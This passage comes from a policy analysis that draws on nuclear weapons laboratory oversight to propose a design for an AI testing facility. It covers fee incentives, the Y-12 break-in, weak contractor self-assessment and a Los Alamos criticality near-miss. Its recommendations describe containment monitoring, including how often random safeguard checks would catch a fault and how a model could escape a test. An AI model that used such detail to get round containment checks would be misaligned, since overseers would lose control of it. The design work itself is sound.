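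The scores also left out hazards that do not show up in injury figures. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014) rated operations at Los Alamos "Unsatisfactory", yet the same chapter found that the laboratory was meeting expectations on environment, safety and health. The laboratory had just won an award for its safety programme, and its director told staff that injuries were lower than ever. But a low rate of trips and cuts did not indicate what was happening inside the drums. Similarly, an AI testing facility could complete every training course and encrypt every laptop while a test network had an open connection to the internet.

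Some nuclear scientists thought the cut was an overreaction. James Conca, a nuclear waste expert, blamed one person's terrible mistake and called the radiation release trivial (Los Angeles Times, *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident*). The health effects were small, as he said, but the cost was enormous, and several people had a chance to correct the mistake.

### What the penalty was worth in advance

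The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2017 that the accident had cost the federal government an estimated $1.5 billion so far. The $57 million fee cut was less than 4 percent of that.

Suppose the laboratory could have taken a precaution, such as having a chemist approve every new absorbent, that cut the chance of the accident by two percentage points. On average, it would have saved the operator 2 percent of $57 million in fee, or about $1.1 million, and the public 2 percent of $1.5 billion, or $30 million. An operator that cared only about its fee would have refused this precaution if it cost the operator more than $1.1 million, even though it was worth 26 times as much to the public.

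Under cost reimbursement, the sponsor would have paid the chemist's salary, but the operator would have borne the delay. If the wait for approvals lowered the operator's score on a single $8 million objective by 15 points, it would lose $1.2 million for certain to save $1.1 million on average, so skipping the chemist would be more profitable.

This calculation is rough and probably overstates the penalty's effect, because it assumes the operator would otherwise have earned the maximum. The operator earned $51.9 million in 2013, according to *Watchdogs Urge Energy Department to Slash Award Fee for Contractor* (2014), a statement by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). On that basis the real loss was nearer $46 million, and the precaution was worth about $0.9 million to the operator. Managers also could not have known that NNSA would be so strict, since it had never made such a cut before.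 But the operator also had a reputation and a contract to lose, and most managers do not want to hurt anyone.

A bigger fee is not a practical way to give the operator as strong an incentive to avoid accidents as the public has. The sponsor would have to put something like $1.5 billion at risk, and no university or nonprofit could accept that. An AI accident could also easily cost far more than the operator's fee, so for safety the sponsor has to rely mostly on rules about how tests run and on people with the power to stop them.

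### Fees earned and fines waived

The Los Alamos cut was unusual. Reporters at the Center for Public Integrity compared ten years of payments to the companies running the weapons sites with the maximum each contract allowed. The operators had earned more than $2 billion, on average 86 percent of the maximum. Los Alamos was lowest at 78 percent, while Sandia and the Kansas City plant reached 96 percent. These percentages appear to include fixed fees, which operators receive whatever their rating, so they make the yearly ratings look somewhat more generous than they were.

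The Center also found that the department's enforcement officials had waived or reduced 19 of 21 major fines, removing $3.3 million of the $7.3 million they said the law allowed. In one case, a molten lithium explosion at Sandia in 2011 lifted the roof off a building and knocked a worker to the floor. The department waived a possible $412,500 fine because the operator had since taken steps to improve its safety culture. Sandia had two more serious accidents before the department granted the waiver, which did not mention them.

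The Center counted violation notices and similar enforcement actions to show that safety was getting worse. The count rose from five in 2013 to 16 in 2015, then fell to 12 in 2016. This is its weakest evidence, because the number of notices depends on how hard officials look as well as on how many accidents happen. James McConnell, NNSA's top safety official, did not dispute the rise in serious accidents but replied that it might have come a year or two earlier, since enforcement lags behind accidents. He also supplied a chart in which workdays lost to accidents stayed fairly steady and below the rate in comparable industries. But the chart used the 2015 industry rate for every year, which hid a steady improvement in industry that NNSA's sites had not matched. The fee and fine figures are solid, but the claim that the danger was growing is less certain.

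Officials have softened other penalties too. In 2012 Livermore scored 78 percent, two points short of earning an extra year on its contract, and NNSA's deputy administrator added $541,527 to its fee to raise the score to the threshold. Los Alamos scored only 68 percent that year and got its extra year through a waiver, according to POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. In 2013 an accident at Livermore sprayed three workers with sulphuric acid and severely burned two of them. NNSA deducted $365,000, little more than 1 percent of the at-risk fee available, according to its fee letter.

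Recent scores remain high. The Los Alamos operator earned 91 percent for 2024, according to Robbins (2024), *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, before its 89 percent for 2025. Livermore's operator earned 91 percent for 2025, or about $46.6 million of $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an analysis by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs. The company that now cleans up old waste at Los Alamos earned 95 percent after shipping nearly three times its annual goal for transuranic waste, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Environmental Management Los Alamos Field Office Awards N3B 95 Percent*.

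When nearly every operator gets about 90 percent nearly every year, the fee gives an operator little reason to do anything differently, even though the high scores may well reflect the large amount of good work these laboratories do. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises federal agencies, similarly concluded that laboratories did not see the award fee as a major motivator, because all of them got most of it.

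### One punishment per event

The Energy Department cannot fine an operator for a violation if the officials who set the operator's fee have already withheld money for the same reason. The Center for Public Integrity compared this rule to the ban on trying someone twice for the same crime. David Michaels, who ran the federal workplace safety agency from 2009 to 2016, told the Center that he had never seen anything like it.

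The rule affected Sandia in 2015, when the department cited the lab's operator for a battery fire in 2012 and for a detonator that went off in a worker's hand in 2013. Minutes earlier, the detonator had been in a one-pound block of explosive. NNSA imposed no fine because it had already withheld $686,000 for the detonator accident and other problems. The operator still received $26.3 million for that year, 93 percent of its maximum fee.

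One reasonable argument for the rule is that two offices should not each set a full punishment for the same mistake without considering the other's. But the rule can leave the decision to officials who also want the laboratory's output. Celeste Monforton, a former federal workplace safety analyst, argued for keeping the two decisions separate. An AI testing facility could do this without charging the operator twice if the enforcement office set the fine on the facts of the accident and then subtracted any fee already withheld for it.

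Indemnity, a government promise to cover claims that would otherwise fall on the contractor, protects operators further. In a 2009 email to Sandia executives, an NNSA official described the business as "extremely low risk", citing indemnity among other protections, and wrote that it took "a complete screw-up/bad faith" to get into trouble.

Some indemnity is probably unavoidable for an AI testing facility. A model that escaped from a test could damage thousands of companies, and a nonprofit would go bankrupt long before it had compensated them all. Few nonprofits would bid on those terms. But full indemnity removes one more reason to be careful. The contract could indemnify the operator for honest accidents but not for harm that resulted from deliberately breaching containment rules or hiding a known danger. In those cases, victims should still be able to claim from the government, which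 could then recover what it can from the operator.

### Why paying for output can weaken safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of pay in 1991. They started from the premise that most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure some much better than others. If the employer ties pay strongly to the measurable tasks, people will shift their effort to those and neglect the rest.

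Suppose a team has 200 hours for evaluations. A proper evaluation takes eight hours to run and two more to check the containment and investigate anything odd, so the team can do 20. If it skips the checks, it can do 25. Under a flat payment, it gains nothing by skipping them. If the sponsor pays $10,000 per evaluation, the team gains $50,000, and at $20,000 it gains $100,000. The sponsor meant the higher rate to buy more testing, but it only made skipping the checks more profitable.

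An operator that cares only about its fee will spend its time on whatever pays most. When the sponsor cannot see whether safety checks happened, the operator earns nothing by doing them, so any payment for output pulls time away from them. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a flat payment with no bonus. This depends on people doing decent work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption for researchers who turned down much higher salaries in industry, but a less reliable one for a company that took the contract mainly for profit.

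Giving safety more weight in the fee helps only if the sponsor can measure safety. Otherwise the sponsor pays for a proxy, such as completed checklists. If the measure is the number of reported incidents, the operator can improve its score by reporting fewer.

There is also evidence that the fee matters less than the theory suggests. An internal Sandia paper from 2010 rejected the idea that contractors work harder when their fee is at risk, saying "we just don't operate that way". Sandia's officials had an interest in making this claim, because they were trying to negotiate a larger fixed fee at the time. It may still be true of the scientists, who receive none of the fee. The repacking at Los Alamos was different, because the bonuses came with a public deadline and a subcontractor whose supervisors were accountable for meeting it.

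For an AI tester, each of the obvious performance measures would cause its own trouble:

- **Number of evaluations.** The operator could split one evaluation into several, or stop each one early. A tester paid by the evaluation would also lose money by spending an extra week on getting the model's best work out of it.
- **Speed.** The easiest steps to cut are the comparison with untrained people and the search for an unexplained network connection, because the final report looks much the same without them.
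- **Developer satisfaction.** A developer about to release a model will be happier with a mild risk finding. The sponsor could reasonably ask developers whether the facility protected their secrets and kept its appointments, provided it asks before they see the finding.
- **Dangers found.** This looks like a cure for the other three, but it would reward false alarms.

The sponsor should still collect most of these figures. It needs to know if evaluations are taking six months each, and it can discuss this with the operator without tying fees or penalties to the figures.

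### Three simpler fees

The first alternative is a fixed fee with nothing at risk. Sandia moved most of the way there in 2014, when its operator's fixed fee rose to $25 million a year and the at-risk part fell from $9.8 million to $2.8 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol 18 No 20*. A fixed fee removes the reward for rushing and saves officials from arguing over whether a laboratory deserves 89 or 91 percent. It also removes the sponsor's mildest penalty, a reduced fee, leaving few options between complaining about mediocre work and eventually replacing the operator. The Sandia change is weak evidence about safety because a new company took over the laboratory in 2017.

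The second is to pay a nonprofit operator no fee at all. Even the University of California had a fee when it ran Los Alamos alone. For 2004 it could have earned a fixed $3.5 million and up to $5.2 million more, and it received $2.9 million, according to NNSA. A nonprofit has some costs that a sponsor will not reimburse, and it needs reserves for a bad year. Without a fee, it may seek the money elsewhere, perhaps by inflating its overheads or taking grants from the developers whose models it tests. The sponsor would also have no fee to withhold after a serious failure.

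The third is a modest fee that the operator keeps unless it works unsafely or conceals something. The clauses that NNSA and the Energy Department used in 2014 already work partly this way. Such a fee avoids rewarding output and still lets the sponsor punish a disaster. But penalizing unsafe work also gives the operator a reason to hide it. At Los Alamos, the operator itself disclosed that it had broken hazardous waste rules, and NNSA still wrote that the violations compounded the severity of the accident.

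The penalty for hiding a failure has to be much larger than the penalty for the failure itself. Suppose the operator thinks the sponsor has a 20 percent chance of discovering a hidden failure, and the operator would lose its whole $3 million fee if that happened. Hiding the failure would then cost it $600,000 on average, so any penalty above $600,000 for a reported failure would make hiding it cheaper. The sponsor should keep the penalty for reported failures well below that amount or get much better at finding hidden ones.

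People will also disagree about what counts as unsafe, because a testing team may follow every rule and still lose control of a model that is more capable than anyone expected. If the operator loses its fee for that, it will avoid the most dangerous models, which are the ones the public most needs it to test. The contract should tie the penalty to things the operator could control, such as starting a test without the required containment or continuing after an unexplained alarm.

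The third option looks best for an AI testing facility, with a small fee and precautions paid for as ordinary costs. It depends on officials being willing to impose the penalty, and the nuclear record on that is discouraging. After the Los Alamos waiver for 2012, Congress required NNSA to report any future waivers to its committees. Nuclear Watch New Mexico credits this requirement with effectively ending the practice. The sponsor of an AI testing facility could accept the same duty from the start, and publish its reasons whenever it lets the operator keep money it would have lost under the contract.

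## Overseeing the operator

A sponsor can penalise only the failures it finds out about, and at a US nuclear site it learns of most of them from the contractor that runs the site. Several other bodies monitor the work, but most can only give advice. Sosson (2026) notes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the Energy Secretary is by law both "operator and regulator" of the defence nuclear sites. The department that wants the weapons work done therefore also decides how safely the contractor must do it.

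### What each layer can see and order

| Layer | What it sees | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's assurance system | Nearly all the work, through the staff's own checks and reports | Repairs and changes within the operator's organisation |
| Federal site office | Daily work, in person and through the operator's reports | Corrective plans from the operator, under the contract |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Whatever it requests for a planned review | Nothing, though managers must address its findings |
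| Inspector General | Records and witnesses, often after a complaint or an accident | Nothing on safety, but it can open a criminal investigation |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear work at ten sites, day to day at five of them | Written answers from the department |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records and interviews for a long audit | Nothing |
| Congress | Mostly what the others report, plus its own hearings | New laws and budgets |

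The operator's assurance system does most of the monitoring. If a technician notices a worn glove on a glove box, a sealed case for handling plutonium, the operator should record the problem, rank it by risk, fix it, check the fix and warn other teams that use the same equipment. If ten gloves wear out in a month, managers and the sponsor should both see the trend. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) lists six required elements, including credible self-assessments, prompt reports to the sponsor and a way to check that the system works. Operators can choose how to provide these elements.

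The federal site office is mainly responsible for supervising the operator, because its staff know the local hazards best. Department rules require it to adjust how often it inspects each area according to how well the assurance system works there. If officials overrate the system, they will inspect too little.

The Office of Enterprise Assessments is the Department of Energy's own team of independent assessors. The department's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order signed in August, gives the team access to sites, staff and documents but no authority over operations. If assessors find an imminent danger, they must tell the responsible manager at once and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. The manager must then reduce the risk. For lesser findings, managers approve their own corrective plans, and the assessors comment on a plan only if the manager asks. If lower officials cannot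 settle a dispute about the facts, the Deputy Secretary does.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it doubted that the Department of Energy could put safety ahead of production without outside scrutiny. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes an agency of about 110 staff that covers roughly 100 facilities. The Board publishes weekly reports by its resident inspectors. It cannot make rules or fine anyone, but it must publish its formal recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must answer them in writing. In its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, the Board objected that Los Alamos had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material crashed off a cliff.

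### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three activists entered the high-security zone at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Huotari (2012) reported that one of them was an 82-year-old nun. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country.

According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), the trespassers cut through three fences and set off several alarms, but nobody promptly sent an officer. A guard inside the building turned a camera towards the zone but missed the trespassers, although it showed them breaking through. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the trespassers began beating on the wall with a hammer, guards took them for maintenance workers,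 who they said often turned up in the dark without warning.

The first guard to drive over noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived. He lost his job within two weeks. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* objected that the only person held accountable was the one who had caught the intruders. By the Inspector General's account, his response was poor, but the trespassers had already reached the building by then, for reasons that went back months.

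A fixed camera covering the spot where the trespassers came in had been broken for about six months. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical, and the Department of Energy required repairs to critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Some of Y-12's equipment had also lost a function that would probably have exposed the trespassers as soon as they entered the zone. Nobody knew how long that function had been out, because the routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

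The repair backlog grew because the repair workers also had to install an $85 million security upgrade, with no extra staff. When a device failed, the site used a "compensatory measure", which usually meant sending a guard to look. A senior security official at headquarters thought that too many of these measures, along with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The guard company, under pressure to save money, had ended nightly interior patrols and planned to cut 70 staff. Headquarters justified the savings partly by pointing to better technology, even though the site was relying on guards to cover for broken equipment.

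The work was also split between two companies. One ran the plant, including its cameras and alarms, and the other employed the guards under a separate contract with NNSA, the plant's sponsor. The guard company raised many concerns about the new equipment and sometimes recommended delaying it. A joint working group agreed that a number of these concerns mattered for security, but the plant operator's project manager put many of them off as later enhancements. The manager could not say how many had been addressed before the break-in.

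### Why the federal staff did not act

The federal officials at Y-12 knew about the broken equipment because they received a daily list of it. They told the Inspector General that under the contractor assurance system they "could no longer intervene". They believed they could not make the operator finish a repair if it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official had instructions to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they worked.

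Headquarters knew less than the site office, which sent it quarterly reports based on the operator's self-assessments. NNSA used those reports to rate the operator highly, so the federal rating reflected the operator's opinion of itself. Senior officials regarded Y-12 as one of the best sites in the complex. In its defence, NNSA cited a departmental review from May 2012 that had found a high probability of detecting intruders. That review covered only the alarm system, and the alarms did go off during the July intrusion.

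Nobody had assessed the faults together. Suppose a camera, an alarm and a patrol each miss one intruder in ten. If they fail independently, one intruder in 1,000 gets past all three. If the camera is broken, one in 100 gets through, and if guards also ignore the alarm, one in ten does. Each fault looks tolerable on a daily list because another safeguard is still working, but each makes a break-in ten times as likely to succeed.

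After the break-in, officials reclassified the cameras as critical within a day and started repairs. NNSA put the guards under the plant's main operator and asked that company why it should not lose its contract.

The department also sent inspectors, who planned to give a sample of guards a knowledge test. The day before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard company vehicle. Many employees, including captains and lieutenants, had received the questions and answers, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* explains that someone had emailed the test for comments on whether the questions suited Y-12, without specific instructions to keep it secret. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but they doubted the testimony of contractors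 who denied intending to. Even if nobody meant to cheat, the test could not have measured the guards' knowledge once the answers had circulated.

### Assurance systems since Y-12

Fourteen years later, the department still has no definition of a good assurance system. GAO examined three sites where contractors clean up old nuclear waste. The federal offices at Hanford and Idaho had rated their operators' systems effective without defining "effective" or saying what standard they had applied. The Los Alamos office listed several concerns and gave no rating. These were the latest ratings available and covered 2021 and 2022.

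The operators' own figures made the ratings hard to believe. At Hanford, the operator reviewed a sample of its most serious recorded problems and found that it had closed nearly 40 percent of them improperly and documented them poorly. The Idaho operator reported 15 events in eight months that risked exposing workers to too much radiation. At Los Alamos, a breakdown in the cleanup operator's training programme led to a stop-work order in 2023 and a 90-day delay. GAO chose these sites partly for the size of their contracts, so they may not be typical.

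A wider review supports this. In 2024 the department's independent assessors examined about 4,000 recorded problems at nine sites and found that operators had mishandled a quarter of them. Four operators had classed hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, and then fixed them late or not at all.

Assurance systems are still worth having. Hanford's operator found its own bad closures, which a small federal office might never have noticed. But an operator's opinion of its system is not evidence that the system works. In an industry survey in March 2026, 62 percent of contractor staff called their systems effective, while 67 percent of department staff said "somewhat effective". Only 61 people answered, but contractor staff gave the more favorable ratings, as one would expect.

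### The case for lighter oversight

Critics of federal oversight also have a serious case. In its 2013 report, the National Research Council committee on the weapons laboratories warned that the laboratories' relationship with NNSA was becoming dysfunctional. The committee thought the government's attention to detail was making scientists more averse to risk, and shared a concern that they might do fewer experiments. NNSA said it managed with "eyes on and hands off", but laboratory staff said it specified tasks and no longer treated them as partners.

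The laboratories' directors made a similar argument at a conference in January 2026, which Wilden covered in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*. According to Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE moving forward with Project Velocity*, the directors said that officials tend to add a rule after each accident and then find it very hard to remove. They wanted "risk-based oversight", with more use of ordinary commercial standards where the hazard is low. Tri-Valley CAREs, which opposes the changes, replied that the accidents behind those rules had exposed real weaknesses.

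Both can be right about different rules. Requiring a federal signature on an order for office supplies protects nobody. But the Y-12 officials lacked information from sources other than the operator, and they believed they had no authority to act on what they knew. They were not overwhelmed by detail, and the site already had rules about cameras, radios and patrols. A sponsor could drop hundreds of approval requirements and still test the cameras.

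The harder disagreement is over who decides which hazards are low. Under risk-based oversight, a low rating means fewer checks, so whoever assigns the rating largely controls the oversight. Y-12 rated its own cameras, and the four operators in the 2024 review rated their own safety breaches. The reformers would let operators make more of these judgements because operators know the work best, while their critics point out that operators also gain most from a low rating. The record supports the critics, at least for work where one failure could be catastrophic, but the laboratories' complaint seems fair for everything else.

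### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Safety Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when the chair's term ended. Another departure that October left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Without a quorum, the Board cannot hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer. According to GAO, after a year without a quorum it can offer essentially only non-binding advice, and it reached that point in January 2026. In November, the Arms Control Association complained in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

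An earlier reform made this worse. In 2018, outside reviewers found the members so divided that staff morale had collapsed. Congress then barred members from staying past the end of their terms unless they were needed for a quorum, partly so that uncooperative members would leave. But each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. The two members serving in 2025 had each waited more than a year for confirmation, and one had lost nearly two years of her term before she was sworn in.

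The Board's staff still inspect, and the departing acting chairman authorized senior officials to demand reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that the Board warned Congress in August about a June fire in a glove box at Los Alamos, the fourth preventable one since 2023.

The Board's access has become a bigger problem. The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access". But according to Neugeboren (2026) in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, its chair told Congress in summer 2026 that it could not get unredacted reports, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous work. The schedules may matter most, because inspectors who don't know when dangerous work will happen can easily miss it.

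The department has also been rewriting its safety rules. It must publish changes to formal regulations and invite comments, but it can change its internal orders without doing either. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the department cut more than 750 pages from the orders for a group of experimental commercial reactors, and shared the new versions with the companies before the public saw them. One change removed the requirement to name an engineer responsible for each critical safety system. The department called the requirement an "unnecessary burden" and said the changes would not jeopardise safety. It later published the orders, which do not apply to the weapons laboratories.

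The Department of Energy changed its rules for the national laboratories on 13 August 2026, under an initiative first called Project Velocity. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the changes as a response to three decades of independent reviews that had found the rules too complex, and promises to keep strong oversight. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reports about 58 revised or cancelled directives, while Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur count 50 in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked the Inspector General to find out whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording and what safety analysis supported it. They also objected that the changes eliminated standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. If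 so, it will be harder to tell whether the new rules are working.

Another weakness of the August order on the department's independent assessors is that it forbids them to duplicate "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems", which GAO describes as covering all of a site's operations. Read literally, the ban would leave the assessors very little to do. But the order also requires them to evaluate the assurance systems and allows them to follow up serious doubts about earlier assessments, so its effect will depend largely on how officials interpret it.

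It is too early to know whether any of this has made the sites less safe. But the department is relying more on operators' own checks while the main outside check is at its weakest. GAO has also just found that federal offices cannot show whether the operators' checks work.

### A design for an AI testing facility

The sponsor of an AI testing facility should start with a small technical office inside the building. For a facility of about 60 people, four or five engineers might be enough, provided they can run an evaluation and read a network log without help. They should attend the most dangerous tests and repeat some of the operator's checks. They should leave purchases, travel, working hours and most research methods to the operator, and audit the spending once a year.

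The contract should state that any of these engineers can pause a test, so that none of them can later claim they lacked the authority. A pause costs money and may upset a developer with a launch date. The sponsor should pay for the lost time and extend the operator's deadline, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Otherwise the engineers will feel pressure to be certain there is a problem before they raise it.

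The office also needs its own information about the facility. Records of network connections, staff access and equipment faults should go straight to a system that the sponsor controls and the operator cannot edit. Developers will reasonably worry about copies of their models' outputs, so those copies could stay on the facility's computers, where the engineers can read them. A daily summary written by the operator would be easier to read, but federal officials at Y-12 had such a summary and it was not enough for them to oversee the site properly.

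Unannounced checks should test whether a safeguard works, not merely whether it is switched on. An engineer could send a harmless message from inside the sealed test network to see whether the barrier blocks it, whether an alarm sounds and whether anyone responds. If the facility has 40 such safeguards and the office tests five at random each month, the office has a 55 percent chance of finding a fault that lasts six months. Testing five a week raises the chance to about 97 percent, but finding the fault still takes eight weeks on average. A dangerous test may last only a day, so the operator should also check all the safeguards for that test just before it starts.

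The Energy Department announces most of its independent reviews in advance. Even for surprise visits, its assessors must consult "trusted agents" from the offices responsible for the site, partly so that guards do not shoot an inspector by mistake. An AI facility has less need for advance notice. One engineer from the sponsor could keep the schedule and tell a single safety officer on the operator's staff, and only when a check might interfere with a live test.

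The sponsor also needs oversight, because it may be as eager as the operator to finish a test. An outside board of perhaps five people, with experience in AI evaluation, computer security and high-hazard industries, could provide it. The board should not set the facility's budget, because if it had to divide money between testing and safety, it would end up defending compromises it ought to criticise. The legislature should fund the board directly, so that the sponsor cannot respond to criticism by cutting the board's funding.

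The Safety Board's troubles suggest further rules. Members should stay in office until their successors arrive, and more than one official should appoint them. These safeguards matter even more for AI because a White House office has already asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. If seats are vacant, the remaining members should still be able to publish recommendations that the sponsor must answer within, say, 60 days. Any refusal of access should be in writing and reach the legislature within a week.

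It is less clear whether the board should be able to give orders. A board that can stop tests is harder to ignore, but the sponsor might then leave safety decisions to part-time outsiders who are not in the building. A narrower power would probably work better. If the sponsor or operator refused the board access to a type of test, those tests would stop until the board was given access.

### Signs that oversight has become paperwork

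The Inspector General's earlier reports on Y-12 and the surrounding Oak Ridge sites, summarised in its 2012 report, contain warnings that a sponsor could have acted on years before the break-in. Several would look much the same at an AI testing facility:

- The records describe the plan instead of what happened. In 2005, investigators found that Oak Ridge guards had spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned. Managers reported the planned hours as actual hours, and guards signed attendance sheets for training they had not received.
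- Staff see the test beforehand. In 2004, investigators found that two guards had viewed computer simulations of the scenarios for a performance test, and heard of similar problems going back to the mid-1980s. The leaked test of 2012 should have surprised nobody.
- The sponsor pays for finished work without checking the date. Y-12's operator received $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, two of which it had finished late.
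- Practical tests go much worse than the reports would suggest. When investigators watched dog teams at several of the department's sites search for explosives, half of the teams failed.
- A temporary measure has no end date. At an AI facility, this might be an employee who watches a screen because the automatic cut-off is broken, and who is still watching it three months later.
- Several reassuring documents turn out to have one source. The sponsor can check this by picking a sentence from its latest report, such as "the test network is isolated", and asking who last tried to get out of it.

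## Building a workforce that stops unsafe work and reports problems

Five federal engineers cannot watch 60 testers, so the first person to notice a problem at an AI testing facility will usually be one of the operator's staff, often a junior one. The operator needs that person to stop the test and report the problem, even when doing so is inconvenient.

Stop-work authority lets anyone on a job halt it when something looks unsafe, without a manager's agreement or proof of danger. Someone with the right expertise then decides whether to restart. Under a policy of reporting without punishment, managers do not discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly, but still discipline anyone who knowingly breaks a rule or hides a failure. This policy matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because often only the people in the room know about them.

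Whether workers stop unsafe work and report problems depends on how leaders respond to bad news. If a manager thanks an engineer for raising a problem and then moves her to a duller project, her colleagues will remember the reassignment.

### The plutonium rods at Los Alamos

When too much plutonium sits too close together, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. This self-sustaining chain reaction, called criticality, gives off a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. At least 60 such accidents have killed 21 people, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). Three of those killed worked at Los Alamos.

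On 11 August 2011, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011), a worker at the laboratory's plutonium facility wanted photographs of eight plutonium rods in a glove box. The colleague who was going to hold up the rods was at a late lunch, so he started without her. He was not authorised to use that glove box, and he saw the posted limits but did not read them. He took the rods out of the canisters that kept them apart and put all eight together. He then propped some of them on a striped metal bar meant to keep two groups of rods separate.

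His colleague came in and thought something was wrong, although nobody else had reacted. She suggested he put the rods back while she called her supervisor. The facility's rule was to touch nothing, stand at least 15 feet away and wait for instructions, because hands and bodies reflect neutrons and make a chain reaction more likely. Her supervisor let a casting job in the same room continue, and some of its crew did not learn about the problem for 20 to 30 minutes. The criticality specialists took about 40 minutes to arrive, partly because they did not know where their vehicle was in a three-storey car park.

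It is unclear how close the rods came to a chain reaction. The worker had exceeded the limit by roughly 25 percent, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but such limits include a safety margin. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality expert, thought the workers "got lucky", because they could have brought in more rods for the picture. The laboratory classified the event as a "management concern", but one of its senior safety officials told staff it was the most severe in years.

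The stop-work rule failed, however great the danger was. Both workers held current certificates, but neither had dealt with a criticality problem before. Each group certified its own people, and the quarterly check could be just watching someone move a single item correctly. The engineer who noticed the problem had the authority to stop the work, but she had not practiced enough to do it properly under stress.

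### How production pressure worked

The rods were due to stay in the glove box for at least a month, and the laboratory's investigators found no time pressure to take the photographs. By contrast, a federal report on the 2011 lithium explosion at Sandia, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, described a project "sufficiently behind schedule so as to encourage short cuts".

At Los Alamos, the pressure more slowly affected the specialists whose job was to tell production staff when to stop. Their programme already fell short of many industry standards in 2005. When the commercial consortium took over the laboratory the next year, the Department of Energy offered it bonuses for meeting production deadlines. Bowen recalled that production staff worked as close to the safety limits as they could and sometimes exceeded them. The new operator promised to meet the standards by 2007, but the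 date slipped to 2008, then 2010, then 2011. It also set up a criticality safety board, but in 2010 federal reviewers found no record of it ever meeting.

Bowen told the Center for Public Integrity that an official from URS, one of the companies in the consortium, had said the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme and that he could make more money by replacing its specialists with URS employees. The official did not respond to the Center, and Bowen may have had a grievance. But a former senior federal official had heard similar accounts, and a group of government experts reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

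By Bowen's count, 12 of the 14 specialists left within about 18 months. In July 2013, the chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent the Energy Secretary a staff report on the consequences (Winokur, 2013). The laboratory had decided it needed 17 analysts, but it had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. Of the 419 operations with plutonium and similar materials in the building, 110 had no proper criticality evaluation.

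The same report describes a May 2013 visit during which the Board's staff found a container of nuclear material in part of a glove box where none was allowed. The laboratory correctly evacuated the room. At a meeting the next day, several workers and production managers argued that the container's location should not count as a violation because there were no liquids in the glove box at the time, but senior managers overruled them.

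### The long halt

In mid-2013, four federal experts warned Neile Miller, the acting head of NNSA, that Los Alamos had too few people who knew how to prevent a criticality accident. She phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended closing the facility. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) gives her account of the call. McMillan was reluctant because he believed he could fix the problems while work continued, but he changed his mind and halted the work within a day.

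McMillan told staff that a pause of less than a year would have no significant effect on the laboratory's commitments. Low-risk work resumed that November, but the laboratory did not declare the restart complete until September 2016, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018). Some work with plutonium liquids still lacked permission in June 2017. By then, the laboratory had missed 29 planned tests of warhead cores and had made no usable new cores since 2011.

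An internal estimate put the cost of a shutdown at up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. At that rate, the first 146 days, before any work resumed, cost almost $200 million. Hiring 13 more analysts at a generous $300,000 each would have cost $3.9 million a year, so neglecting the specialists was a poor choice even for someone who cared only about production.

In 2015 NNSA cited the operator for six violations of nuclear safety rules but did not fine it. NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) gives the operator's corrective actions and earlier fee cuts as the reasons.

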